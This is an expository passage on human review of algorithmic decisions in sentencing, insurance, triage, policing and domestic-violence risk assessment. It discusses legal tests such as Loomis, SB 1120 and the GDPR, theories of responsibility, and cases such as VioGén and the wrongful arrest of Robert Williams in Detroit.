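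In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that judges may consider scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending, if the scores do not determine the sentence. Eric Loomis had received six years in prison after the judge saw a report that included COMPAS scores. He argued that this violated due process, partly because the company kept its method secret. Under the ruling, judges must explain what other factors support the sentence, and reports with COMPAS scores must carry written warnings about the tool's limits.

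The court upheld the sentence because the trial judge "would have imposed the same sentence" without the scores. Green finds it contradictory to allow a score only when it changes nothing, since scores can improve sentences only by changing some of them. This is a little too neat, because a score could reasonably change the outcome of a few close cases without dictating the rest. But Green's more practical objection is hard to answer. People often don't notice how much a recommendation has influenced them, so a judge's sincere statement that the score made no difference is weak evidence. A judge can also write down other reasons after the score has already determined the sentence.

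California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, has a firmer rule for health insurers. Software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may decide that treatment isn't medically necessary. That person must review and consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

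SB 1120's restriction covers decisions against the patient, so an insurer can probably still let software approve treatment. As with VioGén's upward-only override, the law puts the human check where a mistake would hurt the affected person most. It also specifies what the reviewer must consider, which makes a token review easier to expose. If an insurer's log shows that a doctor closed a long file within seconds, the doctor can't have considered the history in it.

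Washington State's 2020 law on facial recognition requires state and local agencies that use the technology to make decisions with legal or similarly significant effects to ensure that those decisions are "subject to meaningful human review". The law defines this term, although Green says that no policy in the survey defines meaningful oversight. The reviewer must have been trained in the technology's capabilities and limits and have authority to alter the decision. The definition does not require the reviewer to look closely at the photographs or to have ever rejected a match. A separate, more concrete provision bars police from using a match as the only basis for probable cause in a criminal investigation. The police in Florida who treated possible matches as sufficient grounds for arrest would have broken such a rule, whatever training they had.

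The possibility of human review also affects which software the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. Under a 2016 statute, some software that advises clinicians is not a medical device if it meets several conditions, including that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. In guidance updated in January 2026, the FDA recommends that designers explain in plain language what the software is for, what data it uses and how it reaches its recommendations. Software for urgent decisions is unlikely to qualify for the exemption, because clinicians may not have time to review the basis for its recommendations.

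The exemption depends on what the designer intends and what the software shows, not on whether doctors read the explanation. Earlier trials give little reason to assume that an explanation will protect doctors from a wrong recommendation. The exemption also creates an incentive similar to the one Green criticises in the laws on solely automated decisions, because a company may avoid FDA review of its software if it can point to a clinician who is able to review the software's reasoning.

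### One hospital under ten tests

A hypothetical hospital's software produces 10,000 triage scores a year, and nurses change 100 of them, an override rate of 1 percent. Written policy lets nurses change any score. All the nurses have taken a two-hour course, and the screen shows the measurements behind each score. According to the log, nurses confirm half of the scores within five seconds. The hospital has never planted errors to test whether nurses catch them, and it has never asked the software's maker how often the software is wrong.

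No country applies all the tests. Three of the American tests concern other kinds of decision, so the table treats them as if they covered triage.

| Test | What someone must show | Is evidence of actual use necessary? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 and the EU guidelines | Nurses have the authority and competence to change scores, and really influence them | Yes | Doubtful, because of the five-second confirmations |
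| SCHUFA | The hospital does not draw strongly on the score | Yes | Unknown |
| UK GDPR Article 22A | Nurses are meaningfully involved before the score takes effect | Yes | Doubtful, for the same reason as under the GDPR |
| SB 1120 | A clinician considered the patient's own history and circumstances | Yes, in each case | Fails for many quick confirmations |
| Tameside, on Huq's argument | The hospital made reasonable inquiries about the software | No, but evidence of inquiries is | Weak, since it never asked for the error rate |
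| AI Act, Article 26 | Reviewers have competence, training, authority and support, and the hospital monitors the system | Partly | Passes on training and authority, but support and monitoring are doubtful |
| AI Act, Article 14 | The designer built a system that people can oversee effectively | Mostly no | Probably passes |
| Washington's definition | Reviewers have training and authority | No | Passes |
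| *Loomis* | The decision-maker gave reasons besides the score | No | Passes if nurses write down a reason |
| FDA exemption | Clinicians can independently review the basis for the recommendation | No | Probably fails, because triage is urgent |

The hospital could pass Washington's test with its policy and training records, before nurses had seen any patients. A written reason would satisfy *Loomis*, even if the nurse pasted in the same one every time. Under the GDPR, Article 22A and SB 1120, the hospital has to show what nurses do with real scores, and its own log is the main evidence against it.

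The 1 percent override rate is weak evidence of whether a human made the decisions, although a regulator following the guidance against "routinely" applying recommendations might see it as a warning sign.

The hospital could investigate the SCHUFA question with the experiment described earlier, hiding the score for a random half of patients and comparing how often nurses' decisions match it in each half. Suppose the decisions match the score in 85 percent of cases when it is hidden and 99 percent when it is shown. The score would then be changing about 14 decisions in every 100, and nurses would have reached the same result without it in most of the others. No court has said whether 14 in 100 amounts to drawing strongly on a score, but the hospital would have a far better argument with this figure than with its override rate alone.

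Even good evidence that the nurses review and change scores would not show that they protect patients. Suppose they spent two minutes on every patient, read every measurement, and then changed 1 percent of the right scores and 1 percent of the wrong ones. A court could reasonably find that they were meaningfully involved, although 99 percent of the software's errors would still reach patients. None of the ten tests expressly requires the hospital to measure how many errors its nurses catch. Article 14 and Tameside come closest, if regulators take the word "effectively" in Article 14 seriously and if judges applying Tameside accept that a hospital should know how well its safeguard works.

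## Assigning responsibilities before the system is used

The hospital in the last example had never asked the software's maker how often its triage scores were wrong, perhaps because nobody there had that job. The nurses confirmed scores, the managers ran the two-hour course, and each group could assume that somebody else had checked the software.

Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, discusses software that helps pathologists diagnose a blood cancer, and asks who would be responsible if it contributed to a wrong diagnosis. The responsible party might be the clinician who accepted the recommendation without enough scrutiny, the developer who released an overconfident model, or the institution that introduced it without adequate safeguards. Gitau considers the question unresolved. It is easier to answer before the software is used, because each party would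 have failed at a different task, and a hospital can assign those tasks in advance.

### Many hands

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued in the 1990s that the problem of many hands, which Bovens describes for large organisations, is also common in computing. A standard example is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that between 1985 and 1987 gave massive overdoses to six patients, some of whom died. A programmer had written code that failed when staff edited the settings quickly. The manufacturer had removed the hardware safety locks that protected patients on an earlier model, and it told hospitals that an overdose was impossible. Cryptic error messages appeared so often that technicians routinely pressed a key to continue.

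We normally blame people for harm if they caused it and were at fault. In this case, a technician's keystroke triggered the overdose, but the technician had little reason to think it dangerous, and the people most at fault had finished their work long before. Everyone involved can blame somebody else, so nobody may answer for the deaths. Nissenbaum thinks institutions can correct this failure, because contributing to a harm alongside many others does not excuse anyone.

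Johnson (2014), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, describes how investigators can trace an accident back by asking whether the design was adequate, the parts met their specifications, the instructions were clear and users followed them. Each contributor then answers for their own part. This works well for mistakes people made but less well for omissions, which is the best reason to assign duties before launch. If no one at a hospital was supposed to ask for the software's error rate, an investigator can't say who failed to ask.

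### The responsibility gap

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that machines that learn while in use can do harm for which nobody is responsible. He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control. A manual describes what a machine will do, so a user who follows it controls the machine and is responsible for the result. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. But a learning machine changes its own rules after it leaves the factory, and then neither the user nor the manufacturer can predict what it will do. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer did not program that behaviour, and the building's owner did not ask for it.

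Matthias also considers software that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist. An expert could verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but Matthias dismisses this as "the trivial solution", because nobody would need the machine if an expert were available. Hospitals with an override do have an expert available, but many buy software to save experts' time and may then leave them too little time to check its output.

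One objection is that somebody chose to use the machine. Johnson argues that people can decide to use a system that nobody fully understands and still hold its manufacturer responsible for what it does. The law already does something similar through strict liability, which does not depend on fault. Johnson thinks a responsibility gap will appear only if people choose to accept one. Matthias concedes that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without a proper warning.

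Johnson has the better argument for most systems in hospitals and police forces. VioGén, for example, does not learn while in use. A designer who can't predict a particular mistake can still measure how often mistakes happen. A medical director who knows that an alert misses 20 percent of sepsis cases can answer for the decision to use it, even though nobody could have predicted which patients it would miss.

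Some of the responsibility gap remains. A patient might die of undetected sepsis even though the designer tested the alert properly, the hospital chose a sensible threshold and the nurse examined the patient carefully. In that case, perhaps nobody deserves blame. Goetze, in *Mind the Gap*, proposes that designers are morally entangled with what their systems do, and so have reason to take responsibility even for harm that was not their fault. On that view, the family could still expect the designer to explain what the software had done.

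A hospital planning an override should worry more about an "active responsibility gap", in which nobody is aware, capable or motivated enough to prevent harm. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) describes this gap in a study of people who work with robot swarms in emergencies. The hospital still has time to close it before launch.

### The nearest human

When many people contribute to an accident, the public may blame only one. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that this is often the person nearest to the system, who may have had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Here, a person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology.

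One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. After a fault shut down the reactor, a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. Backup pumps started automatically. But staff had no direct gauge for the water level, and they inferred from other readings that there was too much water. They overrode the safety system and switched the pumps off, and more than a third of the core melted. A presidential commission concluded that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures".

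Elish accepts that the staff made the accident worse, but also looks at the people who had shaped their decision. The designers had left out the gauge. Managers had kept the reactor running despite knowing that the clogged pipe behind the original fault had caused trouble for weeks. Officials had neglected valve maintenance. Yet within two weeks a newspaper blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline.

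Elish relies on a few famous accidents, which can't show how common the pattern is, but there is some experimental support for it. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge hypothetical crashes in which a human and a computer shared control of the car. When both made a mistake, people blamed the human more. According to *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), people who work with AI also tend to blame themselves for failures but share the credit for successes. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives a medical example in which a chatbot recommends a medicine that is dangerous for the patient, and the nurse is blamed for not catching the error.

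Sometimes, though, the nearest person is at fault. A nurse who sees a patient struggling to breathe and does nothing because no alert has sounded can't pass the blame to the designer. Elish's concept gives investigators a reason to ask how much control the nurse had, but it doesn't establish how much control makes blame fair.

### Meaningful human control

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven (2018) try to specify the control that people need. Their theory, which grew out of the debate on autonomous weapons, sets two conditions, tracking and tracing.

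Tracking means that the system responds to the facts that matter and to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it. A system can give good results and still fail this condition. For example, a sepsis alert might rely mostly on whether a doctor has ordered a blood culture, a test for infection. It would look accurate on past records, because doctors order the test for patients they already suspect of having sepsis. But it would miss the patients nobody suspected, because it would be tracking the doctors' suspicion rather than the patients' illness.

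Tracing means that one can always link what the system does to "at least one human along the chain of design and operation". That person must understand what the system can do and realise that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. The responsibility can come from an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but is responsible because they chose to drink before driving. Similarly, a manager who launches an alert without testing it may be responsible for a death that happens while the manager is asleep.

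Tracking leaves open whose reasons should count. A hospital might set its alert threshold so that alerts don't exceed the number of free intensive care beds. The system would track the managers' reasons well and the nurses' reasons badly. Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven's theory is about control, so a system can be well controlled in their sense and still serve a bad aim.

The tracing requirement also seems too easy to satisfy, because a hospital could name the nurse as the one human it calls for. But that person must also understand the system. If people take this seriously, a nurse who has never seen the alert's error rates doesn't qualify, because she doesn't understand what the alert can do. In practice, the hospital will usually need to name several people, because knowledge of the model and the ward is split between the designer and the staff.

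### A reviewer with 40 seconds

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, give more usable conditions for an individual reviewer. An effective reviewer has:

- causal power, meaning that the reviewer can really change the outcome
- epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge of the situation, the risk and what would reduce it
- self-control, meaning that the reviewer can choose an action and carry it out, which requires being alert and free to act
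- fitting intentions, meaning that the reviewer wants to do the job properly

Power, knowledge and self-control are enough to make a reviewer morally responsible. A reviewer who has all three but refuses every claim out of spite is fully responsible for the refusals. To be effective, a reviewer also needs good intentions, so an operator should look for them when it appoints reviewers and avoid incentives that undermine them.

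A doctor at a hypothetical insurer reviews software recommendations to refuse treatment. The screen shows the patient's age, a diagnosis code, the requested treatment and the recommendation. The doctor can't open the medical file and has 40 seconds per case, or 720 cases in an eight-hour day without a break.

The doctor may have causal power, if clicking "approve" makes the insurer pay. If the click only sends the case back to the same software, the doctor has what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option. The doctor clearly lacks epistemic access, because the patient may have already tried the cheaper treatment without success, but that information is in the file, which the doctor doesn't see. Self-control is doubtful, because hardly anyone can stay attentive through 720 nearly identical decisions. The doctor may have good intentions, though a bonus for speed would work against them.

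It would therefore be unfair to blame the doctor for refusing a treatment when only the file showed why the patient needed it. The doctor would still be responsible for mistakes that were obvious on the screen, such as a refusal that treats a 70-year-old as a child. A doctor who knows that the reviews are worthless but keeps signing and tells nobody also bears some responsibility for what follows, and more if the doctor could easily have refused the work.

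The manager who set the 40 seconds and withheld the file is in a different position, because the manager could have changed both. Anyone who has read a medical file knows that 40 seconds is too short. Sterz and colleagues allow several people to be responsible for the same risk, so the manager can be responsible even if the doctor is too.

These conditions don't specify how much knowledge is "sufficient", which Sterz and colleagues accept because the answer varies with the setting. This vagueness creates a problem for operators. If the insurer gives the doctor the file and six minutes per case, it will believe that the doctor knows enough, but the doctor may still miss nearly every error. The insurer should therefore test reviewers on cases with deliberately planted errors before telling them that they are responsible for catching mistakes.

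Reviewers seem to notice when they lack a real choice. In *Don't blame me* (2026), people oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one, and saw a weaker link between their own actions and the crash. Conscientious staff who can override a system only in name may therefore come to believe that the outcome has little to do with them.

### Dividing the duties for a sepsis alert

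An operator can use the same ideas to plan who does what:

1. List every duty that the system creates.
2. For each one, write down who has the knowledge to carry it out and who has the power.
3. If these are different people, move the knowledge or the power until one of them has both.
4. Name the person who will answer for the duty, a deputy for nights and holidays, and the person or committee that will question them about it.
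5. Do not launch the system until every duty has a name beside it.

A hypothetical hospital is about to introduce a sepsis alert. The software scores each adult patient every hour and alerts the bedside nurse if the score passes a threshold. The nurse can confirm the alert, which starts blood tests and intravenous fluids under a standing protocol, or override it and call a doctor. The software company is the designer, and the hospital, represented by its medical director, is the operator. The senior nurse in charge of the ward on each shift is the supervisor, and the bedside nurse is the reviewer.

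| Duty | Who has the knowledge | Who has the power | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring error rates by group | The designer, from other hospitals, and the operator, from its own patients | The operator, which can demand figures before it buys and run its own test | The operator |
| Setting thresholds | The designer knows the trade-off, and supervisors know how many alerts a ward can handle | The operator, if the software allows local settings | The operator |
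| Designing the interface | The designer, with advice from reviewers | The designer | The designer |
| Staffing | The supervisor | The operator, which controls the budget | The operator |
| Training | The designer knows the weak spots, and the supervisor knows the staff | The operator, which pays for the time | The supervisor, once the operator has provided the time |
| Monitoring the quality of overrides | The operator, from its logs and later diagnoses | The operator | The operator |
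| Suspending the tool | Reviewers and supervisors, who notice trouble first | The operator, unless it delegates the power | The supervisor for one ward overnight, and the operator after that |
| Deciding the case | The reviewer, who can see the patient | The reviewer, if the protocol allows a pause | The reviewer, until a doctor takes over |

The reviewer is responsible for one of the eight duties. A hospital whose policy says only that "clinicians remain responsible for all decisions" in effect assigns all eight to the nurse.

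The hospital needs the designer's help to measure error rates by patient group. Suppose 30 of the hospital's dialysis patients develop sepsis each year and the alert misses 6 of them. The best estimate of the miss rate is 20 percent, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 8 to 39 percent. The designer may have data on hundreds of such patients from all its customers. The hospital should demand those figures before it signs the contract, while the designer still wants the sale. If the designer refuses, the hospital can run the software for a few months without showing anyone its alerts, though it will learn little about small groups this way. *Unsafe at any AUC* notes that AI providers commonly disclaim harms that occur after they hand over the product, so the contract should also specify who must report a newly discovered fault, and how quickly.

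Choosing the alert threshold takes knowledge from both the designer and the medical director. Suppose 100 patients a month develop sepsis. At a low threshold, the alert catches 80 of them and gives 900 false alarms. At a high one, it catches 60 and gives 300. If each alert takes a nurse ten minutes, the low threshold uses about five and a half hours of nursing time a day and the high one uses two. The designer can supply the detection and false alarm figures, but it can't judge whether detecting 20 more cases a month is worth three and a half hours of nursing a day. The medical director can, after asking the supervisors what those nurses would otherwise be doing. The same person should choose the threshold and find any extra nursing hours it requires.

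Only the designer can change the interface. According to *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, a badly designed interface can weaken users' sense of responsibility for the decision. But the designer has probably never worked on the ward where the system will be used, so nurses there should test the interface on simulated patients before launch.

The people with authority over the tool are usually too far from the ward. If the alert starts firing for every patient at three in the morning, the nurses will know within minutes, but the medical director will be asleep. A supervisor who can suspend the alert for one ward until morning can stop the disruption. The supervisor also needs a fallback, such as having every patient's temperature and blood pressure measured more often, because the alert may still have been catching some real cases among the false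 alarms.

Adam Hart's experience shows how a protocol can take the power to decide a case away from the nurse who supposedly has it. The hospital should state that any nurse may withhold fluids until a doctor has seen the patient, and that no supervisor may order the nurse to give them based on the alert alone. Because delay is dangerous in sepsis, the hospital must also guarantee that a doctor will come quickly. If it has too few doctors at night to do this, it should solve that staffing problem before launch.

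A table like this can be filed and ignored. One way to test it is to gather the people it names and describe a night when the alert has been silent for six hours because a database connection failed. The group then works out who would notice, whom they would call, and what that person could do. If two people each thought the other was watching the connection, the table needs another row assigning that task.

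### Justifying the tool before use

The hospital in this example checks its own work, and the people who chose the software may be reluctant to find fault with it. Green proposes a stronger, two-stage arrangement for government agencies, called institutional oversight.

First, the agency must explain in writing why an algorithm is appropriate for the decision. If the algorithm violates fundamental rights, is poorly suited to the decision or is untrustworthy, the agency should not use it, even with a human reviewer. The agency must also show evidence that the algorithm improves people's decisions and that its proposed form of human review works. It must then publish this justification, and it may not use the algorithm until the public has had a chance to review the justification and a democratic process has approved it.

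Institutional oversight would reverse the usual burden of proof by requiring an agency to test call workers or police officers before relying on them to catch an algorithm's errors. Under many current policies, an agency can point to a reviewer and assume they will catch errors. Green argues that such policies let agencies and software companies shift accountability for an algorithm's faults onto low-level staff.

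Assigning responsibilities before a system is used could delay useful tools. Green acknowledges evidence that algorithms can predict more accurately and consistently than public servants, so delay can also harm people. Whether the delay is justified depends on how likely the tool is to help.

Suppose a useful sepsis alert would prevent two deaths a month, while a bad one would cause one extra death a month by distracting nurses. Approval takes six months, and the hospital plans to use the alert for the next three years. If the alert is useful, waiting costs 12 lives. If it is bad and the review identifies this, waiting saves 36. Let q be the probability that the alert is useful. Waiting saves lives on balance when

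36(1 − q) > 12q

which means when q is below 75 percent. If the review would identify only half of the bad alerts, the limit falls to about 64 percent, because the other half would still do harm for 30 months. These sums assume that the review never rejects a useful alert and that nobody would notice a bad one in use. Better monitoring after launch would therefore weaken the case for waiting.

Lunde found that only three of 1,357 cleared AI devices had a study of patient outcomes, which suggests that hospitals often can't be confident that a tool helps. A hospital can sometimes gather evidence while using a tool. It could switch the alert on in a random half of its wards, much as the Copenhagen researchers did with emergency calls. Patients on those wards would benefit at once if the alert worked, and comparing them with patients on the other wards would provide the evidence that Green wants.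 If a tool could deprive people of liberty or income, though, it seems right to require evidence before using it.

Public approval has its own weakness, because the agency writes the justification and most people can't check a statistical test. An independent tester would help. Green's proposal doesn't cover private hospitals and insurers, though a hospital board that included patients could ask for the same evidence.

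### Whether accountability makes reviewers more careful

Another objection is that moving responsibility upwards could weaken people's sense of professional duty. A nurse who knows that a committee has approved the alert, and that the medical director answers for its error rate, may feel less need to check it. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* describes a related tendency called "moral outsourcing", in which people use a seemingly objective recommendation to distance themselves from a decision.

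In principle, the nurse is still fully responsible for looking at the patient, even though the medical director is responsible for the threshold. Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied whether people behave accordingly.

A baseline comes from an experiment that Skitka, in *Automation*, reported to NASA. Eighty students performed simulated flight tasks, half of them with an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid failed to announce six events. Students who had it missed 2.44 of these on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. In another six cases, the aid gave an instruction that the other instruments contradicted, and students followed it 3.92 times on average. The researchers had told them that those instruments were always right and that the aid was not. The students did not even overrate the aid, since they put its accuracy at about 82 percent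 when it was really 94 percent. (Across all 100 events, those with the aid still did better, with 89 correct responses against 84.)

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer errors of omission and commission when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Holding them accountable for other parts of the task did not have this benefit. An insurer that questions its reviewers only about their speed should therefore not expect their accuracy to improve.

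The evidence from professionals is weaker. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996) reported in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* that students and commercial pilots who felt accountable checked the automation more. But in a 1998 study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, imposing accountability on professional pilots made no significant difference to their performance. Pilots in that study who said they felt accountable did check more and make fewer errors, whatever the researchers had told them. Careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable, so this doesn't show that feeling accountable made them careful.

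A later experiment, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, had 52 students identify targets in a simulated combat task. Students whose aid was right 60 percent of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80 percent of the time, but the difference disappeared among students who were held accountable. The result is encouraging, though the groups were small and the students had little at stake.

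Students in a laboratory normally answer to nobody, so even mild accountability is a large change for them. Pilots already answer to an airline and a regulator, and would die in a crash. Nurses are more like the pilots, so a hospital will probably gain little by reminding them that they are accountable. Making the medical director responsible for the error rate is also unlikely to make nurses careless, because they will still answer to their patients, their colleagues and their professional board. No experiment has tested this directly, but the drone study gives some reason for concern about arrangements that leave the reviewer no real choice.

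Accountability can also do harm. Sterz and colleagues' analysis, like the earlier calculation of blame, suggests that reviewers may accept a recommendation they doubt if they must file a report after overriding it.

General research on accountability suggests how to avoid this. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Lerner and Tetlock concluded that people think more carefully when they know before deciding that they will have to explain themselves to an audience that is well informed, has no known preference, and cares about accuracy and how they reached the decision. If people know what the audience wants to hear, they tend to say that.

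Each month, the supervisor on the ward with the sepsis alert could pick five of each nurse's decisions at random, including confirmed alerts, and ask how the nurse reached them. Nurses would know about these conversations in advance but not which cases would come up. The supervisor should not show a preference for or against the software. At ten minutes per case, this takes 50 minutes per nurse each month, which the medical director has to include in the staffing budget.

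## Deciding who answers after harm

A hospital can assign every duty to a named person before it launches a system and still not know, after a death, which of those people failed. The software company, the ward and the personnel office each hold part of the evidence, and the easiest part to find is the log entry showing that a nurse clicked "confirm".

In The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher who studies how AI influences human decisions, says that people credit the system when it succeeds but see "a human error that they aren't monitoring properly" when it fails. An investigation that starts with a nurse's conduct will probably end there too, making the nurse the moral crumple zone, the person who takes the blame for the system's failure.

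### The order of inquiry

Take again the patient with internal bleeding who died in the waiting room after a nurse confirmed a score of 4. An investigator can ask five questions, in this order:

| Question | Records to secure | How the answer can change who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| What did the system recommend? | The score, the data behind it, the software version, the time, and what would have happened if nobody had acted | If the software used a three-hour-old pulse reading, the fault may lie with whoever maintains the data |
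| What did the reviewer see and have time for? | The screen as it looked then, the queue and the rota | A nurse with 40 patients and a bare "4" had little chance of noticing |
| What happened to staff who dissented before? | Earlier overrides, appraisals, targets and shift changes | Managers who punished overrides share responsibility for this acceptance |
| What did the operator know about error and override rates? | Audits, tests with planted errors, complaints and minutes | An operator that knew of the fault, or never looked for faults, is in a weak position |
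| What had the designer warned of? | Instructions, lists of known weaknesses, update notices and the contract | A warning that the hospital never passed on counts against the hospital, and a known fault that the designer hid counts against the designer |

The order is partly practical. An update can make it impossible to reproduce the screen, and the EU's AI Act will require operators to keep logs for only six months, while a family may take years to sue. The hospital should therefore copy the first two sets of records within days, before anyone decides whether there is a case.

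Everyone who reads the file knows that the patient died, so the warning signs look more obvious than they did at the time. Safety investigators use a substitution test to correct for this hindsight. The hospital could show ten other nurses the same screen among ordinary cases, giving them the same few seconds for each and not telling them what happened. If eight of them confirm the 4, one nurse's carelessness is a poor explanation for the death. If only one does, the investigator has reason to look harder at the original nurse.

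Even then, someone has to ask whether a better decision would have saved the patient. Courts often find this harder than deciding who made a mistake.

A hospital's own investigators can usually answer the first three questions. They may be reluctant to answer the fourth, which concerns their employer, and unable to answer the fifth without the designer's help. Outsiders often have to sue to get those answers.

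### Spain: a rating that nobody raised

Stefany González Escarraman's husband killed her near Seville in 2016, after a judge had refused her a restraining order and cited VioGén's rating. On 30 September 2020 the Audiencia Nacional, a court that hears claims against Spanish ministries, ordered the Interior Ministry to compensate her parents and children. Vicente Magro Servet, a Supreme Court judge, quotes the judgment at length in *La responsabilidad patrimonial del Estado por defectuoso control de la valoración* (Magro Servet, 2021).

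Scholars disagree about what the system recommended. In the passages that Magro Servet quotes, the court describes the rating as "not appreciated", which was then the lowest of five levels. *Sistemas algorítmicos y prevención de la violencia contra las mujeres* (García Ortiz and Molina Sánchez, 2023) calls it low. *Actuaciones del Cuerpo Nacional de Policía en violencia de género* (Del Pozo Pérez, 2023) says that the software produced "low" and the officers then recorded "not appreciated" without further inquiries. That is hard to accept because the rules at the time, like today's, let officers raise a level but not lower it. Most likely the software produced the lowest level and the officers did not change it.

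The court accepted that the officers, from the Civil Guard, had completed the steps the protocol required. They had assessed the risk, told her about her rights and sent the file to the judge. But they already had, or could easily have obtained, a good deal of evidence for a higher level:

- A doctor had recorded injuries to her neck, chest and left eye.
- Her husband had attacked her in front of their children and his own mother, whom the officers could have questioned as a witness.
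- She said that he had forced her to have sex, and she had once reported him for threatening her with a knife, though she later withdrew that complaint.
- She told staff at the town's equality office that he had tried to kill his first wife in the Dominican Republic. A treaty allowed Spain to ask for his criminal record there.

Five days after she went to the police, her husband walked uninvited into the equality office during her interview. The staff recorded that she turned pale, trembled and wet herself. The Civil Guard was in contact with that office as late as six days before her death but never reassessed her. The rules set no date for reassessing cases rated at the lowest level with no court order in force, so the rating stayed the same unless officers acted.

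The judge who refused the restraining order gave several reasons. The spouses contradicted each other, both had presented injury reports, the husband had no criminal record, and the officers had rated the risk as "not appreciated". The prosecutor had also recommended refusing the order. Given the other reasons, Del Pozo Pérez goes too far in calling the police rating absolutely decisive for the judge. The Audiencia Nacional found only that such ratings are useful specialist information and don't bind a judge.

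The ministry had to pay under Spanish law, which lets people claim compensation from the state for harm that a public service causes and that they had no duty to bear. They don't have to prove that any official was at fault. The difficult part is causation. The court identified three links in the causal chain: the husband who killed her, the judge who refused the order, and the officers who saw no risk. The family had not claimed over the judge's decision, which would have required a separate procedure for judicial error. The Council of State, which advises the government on such claims, had recommended rejecting this one because it did not think the police rating had caused the death. The court instead followed a dissenting member of the Council, concluding that the officers had missed a real risk and that recognising it might have prevented the murder.

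The court awarded €20,000 to each parent and €70,000 to each of the two children, a total of €180,000. The family had asked for about €376,000. The judges awarded less partly because the police had caused the death only indirectly, and partly because they did not accept economic losses the family had claimed.

One part of the dissenting opinion treats the murder itself as unanswerable proof that the rating was wrong. That part is a poor guide for other cases, because an attack can follow even the best possible rating. The rest of the evidence doesn't depend on hindsight. An officer who read the equality office's notes in September 2016 should have raised the rating, whatever happened in October.

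The judgment also leaves open whether the software or the officers made the original mistake. García Ortiz and Molina Sánchez argue that nobody outside the ministry can tell, because the weights are secret. The family could win compensation without anyone finding out, since the ministry designed the system and its police operate it. They add that officers cannot use the algorithm as an excuse, because they could and should have raised the level. But the source of the mistake matters a great deal for protecting the next woman. If officers had left facts off the form, the remedy would be better investigation, but if they had entered everything and the software still gave the lowest level, the ministry would need to change the weights.

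A later case did expose a fault higher up, which no front-desk officer could have corrected with an override. AlgorithmWatch reports that Itziar Prats had recordings of her husband threatening that "we will all end up dead and me in jail". Police using VioGén rated the risk as low, and a judge refused to stop him from seeing their daughters, aged six and two. The father killed both girls. In 2021 the Council of State found a chain of errors by the police, the justice system and the tool, and the state accepted that it owed compensation. According to García Ortiz and Molina Sánchez, the Council especially emphasized that the police had used an outdated version of VioGén when a newer one existed.

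Families who can't prove that better protection would have prevented an attack may get nothing. In *Violencia de género y omisión administrativa*, Molina Sánchez (2026) proposes compensating them for the lost chance of protection. Suppose full compensation would be €200,000, and proper measures would have prevented 30 out of 100 such attacks. A court that requires a probability above 50 percent would award nothing, while one that compensates the lost chance would award 30 percent, or €60,000. Molina Sánchez wants courts to calculate the percentage from VioGén's statistics. In a study of lost-chance cases about neurological care in Spain's public hospitals, judges stated a probability in only 8.9 percent of cases and simply set a lump sum in 85.6 percent.

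The proposal is fairer than an all-or-nothing rule, but its percentages would be unreliable because VioGén's statistics don't show what would have happened without protection. Molina Sánchez's argument about evidence is stronger. A victim normally learns only her risk level and receives a general explanation of the tool, while the ministry holds the assessment and the record of what the police did, so it makes sense to require the ministry to show that the risk level was justified and that officers carried out the measures.

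### Detroit: an arrest that began with a match

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he had not committed. They arrested him outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. After watches were stolen from a shop in 2018, the Michigan State Police had run a still from the shop's security video through facial recognition software, which returned an old driving licence photograph of Williams as a possible match.

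The state police sent the match with a notice, in capital letters, warning that it was only an investigative lead and did not justify an arrest. A Detroit detective then looked for confirmation by showing six photographs to a security contractor for the shop. The contractor, who had seen the theft only on video, chose Williams.

The second identification added very little as a check on the software. The software had picked Williams because his face resembled the one in the video. A person who compares the same video with six faces will tend to pick him for the same reason, so both identifications were likely to share the same mistake. An independent check would have used something other than his face, such as his location on the day of the theft.

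The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represented Williams, summarises the claims in *Williams v. City of Detroit*. The detective allegedly left important facts out of the application for an arrest warrant and so misled the magistrate who approved it. The city allegedly had no policy on facial recognition at the time and had not trained officers in its dangers. Those last two allegations are important because, under American civil rights law, a city doesn't have to pay merely because one of its officers violated somebody's rights. The person must usually show that the city's own policy, custom or failure to train caused the violation, so the fourth question in the order of inquiry can decide whether the operator is liable at all.

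No court decided whether Detroit was liable, because the parties settled on 28 June 2024. The city agreed to pay Williams $300,000 and to change how its police use the technology, as White (2024), in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*, reports. Under the new rules:

- Police may not arrest anyone solely because of a facial recognition match, or because of a match followed directly by a photo line-up.
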